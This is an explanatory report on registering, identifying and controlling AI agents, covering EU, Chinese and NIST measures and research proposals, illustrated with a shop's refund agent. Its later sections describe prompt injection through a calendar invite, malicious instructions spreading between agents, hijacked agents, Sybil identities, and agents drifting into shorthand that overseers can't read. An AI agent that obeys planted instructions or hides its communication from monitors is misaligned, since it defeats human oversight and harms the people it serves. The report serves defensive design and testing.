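So far, the controls have mostly been voluntary. Neither the European Union nor China has a general law requiring companies to register every AI agent. The EU will require registration, and a new assessment after some changes, for AI systems with certain sensitive uses. China has a voluntary identity standard for agents and stricter rules for agents installed on phones and similar devices. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance.

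| Measure | Date | Legal force | What happens when an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Adopted in 2024; duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding law | A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment |
| Chinese notice on devices with installed agents | November 2026 | Ministry rules, tied to the device's network licence | Upgrades need an expert evaluation |
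| Chinese standard for connecting agents | June 2026 | Voluntary, with plans to make identity codes mandatory | The registration provider can update, suspend or revoke the identity |
| China's national identity layer | Launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing, if the agent keeps its key |
| NIST design tenets | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | No legal duty |

### What the EU will require

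The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems largely by their use, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and border control.

Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, the provider of an Annex III system must register itself and the system in an EU database before the system goes on the market or into service. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases or uses it under its own name. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered in national registers instead. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires a provider to register if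 it decides its Annex III system isn't high-risk.

Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database. Most entries will be public, but those for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. An entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and whether the system is still on the market. The provider must keep the entry up to date but doesn't have to list every tool with its permissions, so the database will be more a catalogue of products than a record of running agents.

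Paying refunds isn't an Annex III use, so the shop wouldn't have to register its refund agent under these rules or assess it again after any of the four changes, including the one that gives it access to every customer's records. That would be different if the shop also used the agent to judge customers' creditworthiness or evaluate its staff.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Suppose the shop builds a second agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list, so before using this agent the shop must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

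Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The definition includes no examples, so the answers below are interpretations.

| Unplanned change to the credit agent | Is it a substantial modification? |
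|---|---|
| Someone corrects a typo | No, unless the correction alters how the agent decides |
| A manager raises the credit limit from 50 to 500 euros | Possibly, if the existing safeguards are inadequate for larger loans |
| The agent gains a tool that exports customer records | Probably, because the tool could affect cybersecurity or give the agent a new purpose |
| The supplier replaces the model | Probably, if the new model affects accuracy or another requirement |

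Like the technical rules for re-approval, this test works only for changes the shop knows about, so an unannounced model replacement could leave the shop's assessment out of date.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The shop might avoid many repeat assessments by documenting how the credit agent will learn from repayments and which tests it must keep passing. A plan that said only that the agent "may improve over time" shouldn't qualify, because the Act requires a detailed description of the changes and of how the system will continue to comply.

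For credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, so the change may not need outside approval. The person who signs the assessment may work in the same office as the manager who wants the higher limit. Regulators can inspect the documentation later.

The shop might still have to do this work if it bought the agent. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If connecting a new tool counts as a substantial modification, the shop could become responsible for the whole assessment without realizing it.

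These duties were due to begin for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 111 also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A shop that launched its credit agent in early 2027 could therefore run it unregistered for years, as long as it did not significantly change the agent's design.

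### Identity codes in China

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) guided the development of GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part national standard for connecting agents from different companies. According to MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, then opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's identity. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

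A separate part of the standard covers descriptions of what agents can do, including how to register and update those descriptions. MIIT's explanation includes no rule on which changes require an agent to be verified again. If the refund agent gained its export tool, the shop might have to update the description, verify the agent again, or do neither.

The standard is not compulsory. China's national standards administration announced the seven parts as guiding technical documents on 26 June 2026, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The administration plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code.

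Government policy already favours adoption. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马) reports that on 8 May 2026 three agencies called for key national standards, including the agent interconnection protocol, to be put into practice. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that organisers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries at a conference in Beijing in July. This shows that providers can issue codes, but it does not show that other services check them.

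China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan doesn't yet prescribe how an agent will prove its identity or its authority to act for someone. Without those rules, an identifier would help a parcel company tell two refund agents apart, but not decide which of them to pay.

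### Agents on phones need approval for upgrades

On 6 November 2026, MIIT published a notice that comes much closer to compulsory re-approval. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with a preinstalled agent. These devices must pass tests before they are licensed to connect to the network. According to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, the tests will now check whether the agent works properly with the device, and the manufacturer must have the fraud risk assessed. The agent should also have a unique identity code based on the national standard, so the licensing process gives this voluntary standard some force.

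If the device changes significantly, the manufacturer must report the change and have the device tested again. There is a separate procedure for upgrading the agent:

1. The manufacturer sends MIIT a plan that covers the timing, the scale, the users affected, the services and the security measures.
2. It carries out the upgrade.
3. It sends MIIT a report on the results.
4. MIIT organises an expert evaluation and seeks opinions. Only then may the manufacturer formally offer the upgraded service.

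The order of the steps suggests that some users will receive an upgrade before the experts evaluate it, much like a trial release. The reported rules also don't distinguish small upgrades from large ones. If MIIT applies them to every corrected typo, manufacturers will need a very large number of approvals, as does a company that requires an exact match for each configuration. It's also unclear whether replacing the model on a supplier's own servers, without sending anything to the phone, counts as an upgrade.

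The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and testing bodies will build a database of agent versions and compatible devices, according to 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规*. The database would be useful evidence if a phone's agent began to behave differently after an upgrade.

The refund agent runs on the shop's own systems, so the notice doesn't cover it. The notice might cover a customer's phone assistant that opens the shop's app to request a refund. App stores must encourage developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer hasn't agreed. The shop could therefore keep phone assistants out of its app, but this would also turn away customers who rely on them.

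### How China plans to trace an agent without naming its owner

A public register of agents' owners would help people who suffer harm, but it would also let every platform see who owns each agent. China has built a national identity layer intended to avoid this. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for bodies that help run the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* as ready for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. They report no measurements from its use.

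The design, which they call split-knowledge binding, divides the link between an agent and its owner between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center (SIC) knows which agents belong together but not whose they are. For an individual, registration works as follows:

1. SIC's app sends the person to the ministry's identity service, which checks their identity and face.
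2. The service confirms to SIC that the person is real and supplies a reference number instead of a name. The ministry gives other organisations different numbers for the same person, so SIC can't use its number to find the person in their records.
3. SIC issues the person a digital identifier. The person installs a connector, in the form of an MCP server, on their own computer or cloud account.
4. The agent's public key goes to SIC, which issues a credential linking the key to the person's identifier. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number.
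5. When a service demands proof of an accountable owner, the agent uses the credential to create a fresh proof for that call. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to supply the matching owner's name. Only the legal authority sees the information from both SIC and the ministry. Somebody who stole SIC's whole database would learn which agents share an owner, but not who the owner is.

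This protects against platforms, curious officials and data thieves, but much less against the state, because both bodies belong to the same government and no technical control would stop an improper order to both. The system doesn't notify the person, and no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of logs to check a complete trace. He and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but reply that two orders leave two records, so systematic abuse would be harder to hide than with a single database.

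They also concede that a cryptographic design would resist abuse better. It could require, for example, three of five independent parties to cooperate before anyone could compute the owner's identity. They chose the weaker design because the ministry's service already returns anonymous reference numbers, while a cryptographic scheme would require rebuilding national infrastructure. They add that the state would probably appoint the five parties anyway.

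He and colleagues propose a test for when such a scheme is justified. If companies are the greater threat to an agent's owner, it makes sense to hide the owner from companies and let the state hold the key. If the state is the greater threat, people should hold their own credentials. If courts can't restrain the tracing authority, nobody should deploy the scheme. They apply this test to China but leave the result to legal analysis, so they don't answer the most important question about their own system, which is whether it is justified.

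There is also a smaller privacy gap. He and colleagues say that services can't use a persistent pseudonym to follow an agent from one context to another, but they acknowledge that the agent's public identifier is the same everywhere. Two platforms could compare records and find that the same agent had visited both. If either learned the owner's name some other way, perhaps from a delivery address, both could connect that name to everything the agent had done on either platform.

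The privacy protection matters little for the refund agent, because a company registers through the state's database of organisations and its identity is largely public already. The parcel company wants to know that it is dealing with this particular shop, not just with some verified owner. The credential would also stay valid through all four changes, as would any signature that covers only a key.

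Registration is voluntary under current law, although services can refuse agents that lack a credential. He et al. point out that the pressure to register will grow as more services refuse such agents.

### NIST's guidance

NIST began its own work on agent identity by consulting on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), dated 5 February. The paper asked basic questions: which information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should be fixed or vary with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts such a project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

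The consultation drew about 650 responses. Galluzzo said more of the community wanted to adapt existing standards than to start again. He also warned against "consent exhaustion", when people face so many requests for permission that they stop considering them.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October 2026 and sets out ten tenets. Booth wrote it with two colleagues at NIST and one at MITRE. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in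 a log that the agent can't alter.

The refund agent would fail the first of these tenets if it logged in with an employee's password, even if it never broke a refund rule. But the tenets aren't law, so the shop would face no penalty under them. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. The guide could still matter legally if courts or customers came to treat it as the ordinary standard of care.

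### Proposals for identity and registration

Legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed going further. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare an agent to a car, whose number plate and registration connect it to a person. Their proposal has separate parts for the owner, the agent's properties and the running copy:

- **Identity binding** verifies a person or company and links them to an agent or its actions.
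- **Certification** makes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. Others can check these claims, and the issuer can revoke them.
- **An agent ID** identifies one running instance of an agent and gathers information about it, including its certifications.

Keeping the identity binding separate from the certification of tools would help with reconfiguration. When the refund agent gains its export tool, the shop still owns the agent, so the identity binding can stay as it is and only the tool certification needs to change.

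Chan and colleagues want a way to link an agent to its owner, though they would not necessarily make it compulsory. They expect companies to deal more readily with an agent if they know whom to hold responsible for harm. Such a link could also make it harder for one person to pose as many, for example by sending the shop fifty agents that each claim to represent a different customer with a lost parcel. It could also provide evidence that an agent signed a contract for a particular company, which would make existing contract law easier to apply.

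*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object attached to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents, cryptographically tied to the registry entry, would set out the agent's authority, and software would evaluate them as the agent acts. The documents could also refer to the law in force when the agent acts, so a new consumer-protection rule might restrict the refund agent without anyone at the shop editing it.

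The paper's main argument is that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. A system like the one the paper describes could help when the manager raises the refund limit. If the registered document still set the limit at 50 euros, a 400-euro refund should fail until someone with legal authority changed the document.

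Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and that economies will become unstable if unregistered agents can copy themselves. This prediction is much harder to support than the claim that responsibility can be unclear. They list the formal specification, the threat model, the legislative basis and empirical testing as open questions, so making the scheme compulsory would be premature.

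The law can often assign responsibility without a registry. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the refund agent wrongly promises a customer 400 euros, the customer knows which shop to complain to. Registration would help more when an agent commits fraud and nobody can tell who launched it.

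### Privacy, burden and evasion

The privacy objection is strongest against a public register. A person who uses an agent to compare health insurance may not want insurers to know who they are before they apply. Chan and colleagues reply that binding an agent to an identity doesn't require making the identity public. The record could be open only to authorised parties, or reveal only that a real person is responsible. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the information. The intermediary would then have a valuable list of people and their agents, a problem that China's divided records are meant to reduce.

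Hiding the owner also makes it harder for victims to pursue a claim. Under the Chinese scheme, someone defrauded by an anonymous agent can't find out who owns it and must persuade an authority to start a legal trace. Many people wouldn't bother for a 30-euro loss. He and colleagues present this as a deliberate trade-off. A service that knew it was dealing with anonymous agents could reduce the harm to victims by holding a deposit from each agent.

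The amount of work registration creates depends on what has to be registered. The EU's database will have one entry per system, however many copies are running. Chan and colleagues would give each instance its own ID, because two copies of the same agent can have different users and behave differently. The shop would have to issue those IDs automatically. In the Chinese scheme, the owner proves their identity once and then links each new agent separately, but one link covers all sub-agents that share the agent's connector. This saves work, but the sub-agents also share the connector's key, so a trace can't show which of them acted.

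Evasion is the hardest objection, because the people with the most reason to hide are the least likely to register. Supporters of registration rely on other parties to refuse unregistered agents, as a payment service might. This could work well where an agent has to ask for access, but it would do little against an agent that controls an ordinary web browser and passes for a human customer, or one that breaks into a system. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one limit of their design.

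Criminals can also register through someone else. He and his colleagues expect a black market in verified owners, like those that other real-name systems have produced, and admit that checking a person only once makes this easier. A criminal might pay a student to verify their identity and then link a dozen fraudulent agents to it. The agents' signatures would all be valid, and a lawful trace would lead to the student.

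## What do the existing proposals leave unresolved?

A shop that registers its refund agent, signs the agent's configuration and checks every payment can enforce most rules about a single action by a single agent. Controlling the combined effects of several actions or agents is much harder, and so is telling what an agent is trying to do.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Surapani and colleagues use their review to derive seven requirements for controlling agents. They judge how far ten types of mechanism, from login credentials to sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs), meet each requirement. They also apply the requirements to MCP with OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard, and to Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform.

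| Requirement | What it demands | Mechanism types with substantial or complete coverage | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each action traces back through a verified chain to a person | 3 of 10 | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | A checkable record states who passed on which authority, and for what | 3 of 10 | Substantial | Partial |
| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more authority than it received | 2 of 10 | None | None |
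| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what the agent may learn or reveal from all its actions together | 0 of 10 | None | None |
| Validity over time | Authority ends with the task, or when someone withdraws it | 3 of 10 | Substantial | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent check can block each action | 4 of 10 | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can alter the record unnoticed, and it leads to a responsible person | 2 of 10 | Partial | Substantial |

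A mechanism gets the top rating if it fully covers its own scope, however narrow. Sandboxing, for example, is rated complete for runtime enforcement, although a sandbox can't check whether the refund agent should be emailing a particular courier.

Aggregation bounds are the least covered requirement. Two types of mechanism cover them partially and the other eight don't cover them at all. An illustrative workflow between two companies' agents met none of the seven requirements. Surapani and colleagues attribute the failures on both aggregation and narrowing to components passing each other credentials that don't specify a task. Two of the authors independently rated all 70 combinations of mechanism type and requirement, and initially disagreed on nine. The ratings are judgements about the sources in the review, so a better mechanism may exist elsewhere.

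The problem is older than AI. Suppose a database reveals average salaries but never an individual's. If ten employees earn 3,000 euros on average, and the nine besides Anna earn 2,900 on average, then Anna earns 3,900. Database designers can block combinations of questions that would reveal an individual's salary, or add small random errors to the answers. According to Surapani and colleagues, these defences don't transfer directly to agents, which combine different kinds of information in ordinary language. An assistant that can access someone's calendar, location, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that none of the four sources mentions.

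It is easier to limit how much money an agent pays out than how much information it reveals. An agent with a limit of 50 euros per payment could pay the same customer 45 euros ten times, but the payment system can prevent this by keeping a running total for each customer. There is no similar total for how much information an agent has revealed.

The most promising protection is to label data by its source and restrict where labelled data may go. Once the refund agent has read a customer's order history, the software could stop it from emailing anyone outside the company. That would prevent a leak to the courier, but it would also stop the agent from telling the customer about the refund. The shop could make an exception for the customer and block other combinations of tools with rules like the information barrier from Kaptein and colleagues. But someone has to think of each combination, and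 twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Labels also show only which sources contributed to an email, not what a reader could infer from it.

Surapani and colleagues sketch five benchmark scenarios, but the one meant to test aggregation wouldn't really test it. In that scenario, a calendar agent reads an invitation containing a planted request to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A system could block that email just because a calendar agent has no reason to send it, without considering any combination of actions. A better test would use tasks in which each action is acceptable alone but the combination is forbidden, along with similar tasks in which the combination is harmless. A better system would block more of the harmful combinations without blocking more of the harmless ones. Surapani and colleagues rightly want benchmarks to report wrongly refused actions,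 since a system that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect security score.

### Agents that nobody vouches for

How much the shop can learn about another agent depends on which rules they share. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents have in common:

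- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent. The shop's own translation, refund and reply agents are an example, and the shop can give each of them an identity.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations follow an agreed set of rules. The shop and the parcel company could join a scheme that issues identities to both their agents and expels members who misuse them.
- **Open environments:** no authority covers everyone. A customer's assistant may contact the shop, which may not know who runs it or even whether it is an agent.

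The refund agent could work in all three tiers on the same day. Reid and colleagues list refund disputes among their examples of open environments, because a growing share of the requests come from customers' own agents.

A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues add that a platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. If a shop blocks such an agent for making false claims, the agent can return under a new name with a clean record.

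An agent can also use many names at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. It might register three identities to praise a fourth, making the fourth look like a popular and reliable business partner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. A reputation system that counted every agent as an independent voice would have produced badly distorted scores, even though many owners may have had good reasons to run several agents.

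The strongest remedy Reid and colleagues suggest is to tie each agent to a verified owner and allow each person only one root identity. A shop could then ignore praise from agents with the same owner, and a blocked owner couldn't return just by renaming an agent. But the remedy covers only agents whose owners take part, and in open environments nobody can compel owners to do so. It would also shut out some honest people. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict credential requirements favour organisations that can afford identity staff rather than agents that deserve trust.

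Payment networks offer a partial substitute. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. A merchant could use this to identify an agent that buys something, but not one that only reports a lost parcel.

For many refunds, the shop doesn't need to identify the customer's agent. It can check the order and return the money to the card that paid for it, so a stranger's agent would gain little. This fits Reid and colleagues' advice to treat unknown agents as untrusted and limit what one's own agents can do for them. Checking the order works less well if the agent wants a replacement sent to a new address, because the goods may go to someone other than the buyer.

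To test an identity scheme, researchers could block a set of test agents and pay their operators to get back in. They would measure how long this took, what it cost, and how many honest users of self-hosted agents the scheme turned away. A scheme that raised the price of a new identity from a few cents to 100 euros would make small refund frauds unprofitable, even if it didn't stop well-funded criminals.

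### Declared purpose and observed behaviour

Even a verified owner may not know why their agent did something. Otsuka and colleagues treat this as the most fundamental of five gaps in current identity systems. They argue that the gaps are structural and that more engineering alone won't close them. The last column below shows whether the remedies they propose support that claim.

| Gap | The problem | Would engineering be enough? |
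|---|---|---|
| Intent | Valid credentials don't show whether an agent is serving its owner or an attacker | Probably not |
| Repeated delegation | No deployed protocol proves which person authorised an action three or four agents down a chain | Perhaps for the proof, but not for deciding who is liable |
| Identity integrity | An attacker can hijack an agent, copy its credential or pose as another agent | Largely for copying and posing, but hijacking raises the problem of intent again |
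| Oversight and enforcement | Companies set rules for agents they can't see, and strict rules drive some agents out of sight | Only in part |
| Running cost | Nobody has measured what it would cost to verify every interaction in a very large population of agents | Possibly, once someone has measured it |

Most of the research directions Otsuka and colleagues list are engineering or computer science problems, such as designing signing schemes for delegation, tying a credential to one running copy of an agent, and checking many interactions in a batch. Their description of the gaps as "boundary conditions, not engineering backlogs" is therefore too strong for delegation and cost. They argue that costs could rise with the square of the number of agents, but this assumes that every agent deals with every other, and the refund agent deals with only a few.

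The claim is more convincing for enforcement. If a company blocks every agent without an approved credential, some employees will move their agents to outside services, where the company sees even less of them. If it relaxes the rule, it admits agents it knows little about. Easier registration would help, but the company would still have to decide how much risk to accept, whatever technology it used. Otsuka and colleagues also say that confidence in governance is nearly double the level of monitoring, citing an industry survey that reported 82% confidence and 47.1% of agents monitored. These figures measure different things, so comparing them means little. It is still worrying that more than half the agents went unmonitored.

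Intent is the strongest example in support of Otsuka and colleagues' claim. If planted instructions lead the refund agent to pay a false 45-euro claim, the program, the credential and the amount can all pass their checks, even though the attacker chose the payment. The researchers leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent.

One proposal is to treat an agent's identity as a relationship that a system keeps re-estimating. The owner declares what the agent is for, other systems record what it does, and a confidence score reflects how well the two match. If a refund agent began paying claims without evidence, its score would fall, and a person could investigate before the agent broke a fixed rule.

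The score that Otsuka and colleagues propose would give earlier warning than a credential that is simply valid or revoked, but they provide neither a formula nor a test. A courier strike might lower the score of an agent that was working properly, while a patient attacker could make honest claims for months before a dishonest one. The score also depends on how precise the declaration is, because almost any payment is consistent with "resolving customer complaints".

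A language model could turn a vague purpose into exact permissions, but Surapani and colleagues point out that this is circular: if the model that needs the permissions also writes them, an attacker who manipulates it can widen them. They suggest asking the user to approve the limits or preparing templates for common tasks. A refund template for lost parcels could fix the order, the maximum amount and the card to refund. Templates seem practical for refunds but not for open-ended tasks such as researching a new supplier.

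A fair test of the score would hijack some agents and expose others to harmless changes, such as a busy season, without telling the people monitoring them which was which. Researchers would measure how much money the hijacked agents paid out before an alarm and how often the other agents triggered one. They should run the same test with a simple daily cap on refunds. If the score did no better than the cap, the shop shouldn't let it suspend agents.

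### What agents do together

Checking each agent separately can also miss harm that agents cause as a group. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one connected agent to the next, like a computer worm. Each agent that passes on such an instruction can still have a valid credential.

A company can't assume that its agents are isolated just because it intended them to be. A list of 1,000 approved agents wouldn't show which of the 499,500 possible pairs were in contact.

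Agents can affect each other without sending messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file, as a link. At the shop, one copy of the refund agent might write in the order notes that claims against a certain courier need no proof, and a hundred other copies might read the note and follow it. Each copy's log would show only ordinary reading and writing. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Riedl in which agents, prompted to think about what the others might do, settled into stable roles that nobody had assigned.

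One proposed response is to map which agents influence which and look for unusual concentrations. A company could attempt this for its own agents if it logged their messages and shared files, but the map would omit any channel the company didn't know about. Reid and colleagues say the infrastructure for such monitoring doesn't exist in open environments. They also warn that agents may drift towards shorthand that people can't read. A company could require a plain-language explanation with each message, but the explanation might not match what the agents were doing.

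Agents are also harder to test when they belong to different companies. The shop can test its refund agent and the parcel company can test its own, but neither can test the two together. The shop could build an imitation of the parcel company's agent, but it would then be testing its own guesses about how that agent behaves. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test environment to which each company brings its agents. Researchers could use such an environment to measure progress on monitoring. They would open hidden channels between some agents, leave others to cooperate normally, and ask monitoring teams to find the channels, recording the share found, the time taken and the number of false alarms.

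Many companies may not need this yet. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately built systems of connected agents. But agents that serve different employees can affect each other through shared documents and calendars, so a company could have the problem without deliberately connecting its agents.

### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the published tests were run by the designers of the systems, and they answer quite different questions.

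| Kind of test | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing measurement | Zhou's certificate checks; Lin and colleagues' proofs | How much delay a control adds | Whether the control prevents harm |
| Unit test | Zhou's nine additional attacks | The algorithm handles prepared cases correctly | Whether it resists attackers who choose their own methods |
| Synthetic scenario | Quessadda-Vial's 27 scenarios; Bhadane and colleagues' 42 cases; Santos-Grueiro's tasks | The rules work in situations someone foresaw | How often those situations occur at work, and which others do |
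| Small demonstration | Kang and Wang's six agents | The parts can work together | How often the system makes mistakes |
| Private pilot | Oswal and Cadeddu's system | Companies can connect real agents to the controls | Whether those companies do better than they would have without them |

Strong results of one kind don't make up for missing results of another, because a fast check may be useless and a correct algorithm may guard the wrong thing. Santos-Grueiro's experiments are among the more informative because they also tested models and software that other people had built. Outsiders have also found real failures, such as the flaw in Cursor's approvals, but a failure in an uncontrolled product shows that a control is needed without showing that a particular one works.

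The older building blocks have better evidence from everyday use. Surapani and colleagues found documented production use of software credentials, access rules and sandboxes, mostly within single organisations. They rate tokens that carry identity and narrowed authority from one agent to the next as between a concept and a prototype. Otsuka and colleagues cite the company Block, which runs a full set of standard identity tools in production. Their source is Block's own conference talk, which supports the view that such tools are workable but not that they make agents safer.

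Oswal and Cadeddu come closer to testing a complete system, but they claim no measured outcomes. They say in their summary that four of the five parts are built and running, but their status table lists three as built and two as partial. Building the system revealed faults that a scripted test might have missed. Besides the component that verified nothing for fifty days, they found a catalogue of alerts that no software evaluated and a readiness check that could never fail. All three looked healthy because they reported the absence of errors without confirming that they had done any work.

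A proper trial would compare outcomes with and without the controls. AWS, Microsoft and GoDaddy already operate agent registries, so researchers could look for participants among their customers. For refund agents, the trial might work as follows:

1. Recruit several dozen shops with similar agents and divide them by lot into three groups. One group keeps its ordinary access controls. Another adds a cap on daily refunds and a weekly comparison with the bank statement. The remaining group adds a registry, signed configurations and a check on every action.
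2. Have an independent team make changes in all three groups without warning the staff who operate the controls. The changes would include corrected typos, higher limits, new tools and replaced models, with test accounts in place of real customers.
3. Measure unauthorised payments and data access from bank statements and database logs, which neither the agents nor the suppliers of the controls can edit.
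4. Count the costs as well: legitimate refunds refused, hours spent on approvals, outages, and agents that staff moved outside the system.
5. Publish the plan before the trial starts and the results whatever they are.

The trial would have to be large, because serious mistakes should be rare. Suppose the controls cut unauthorised refunds from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 235,000 refunds in each group. An agent that pays 2,000 refunds a day would take about four months to reach that number. The trial would actually need more refunds than this, because one bad configuration can cause hundreds of wrong refunds, which means the mistakes aren't independent. The planted changes would give results sooner, since the researchers would know exactly when each one happened and whether anyone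 noticed.

The group with the daily cap matters most to a small shop. If it lost almost as little money as the group with every control, the shop would have little reason to pay for signatures and a registry just to protect its refunds. But the cap would not prevent data theft through the export tool, so the trial would have to report stolen data separately from lost money.
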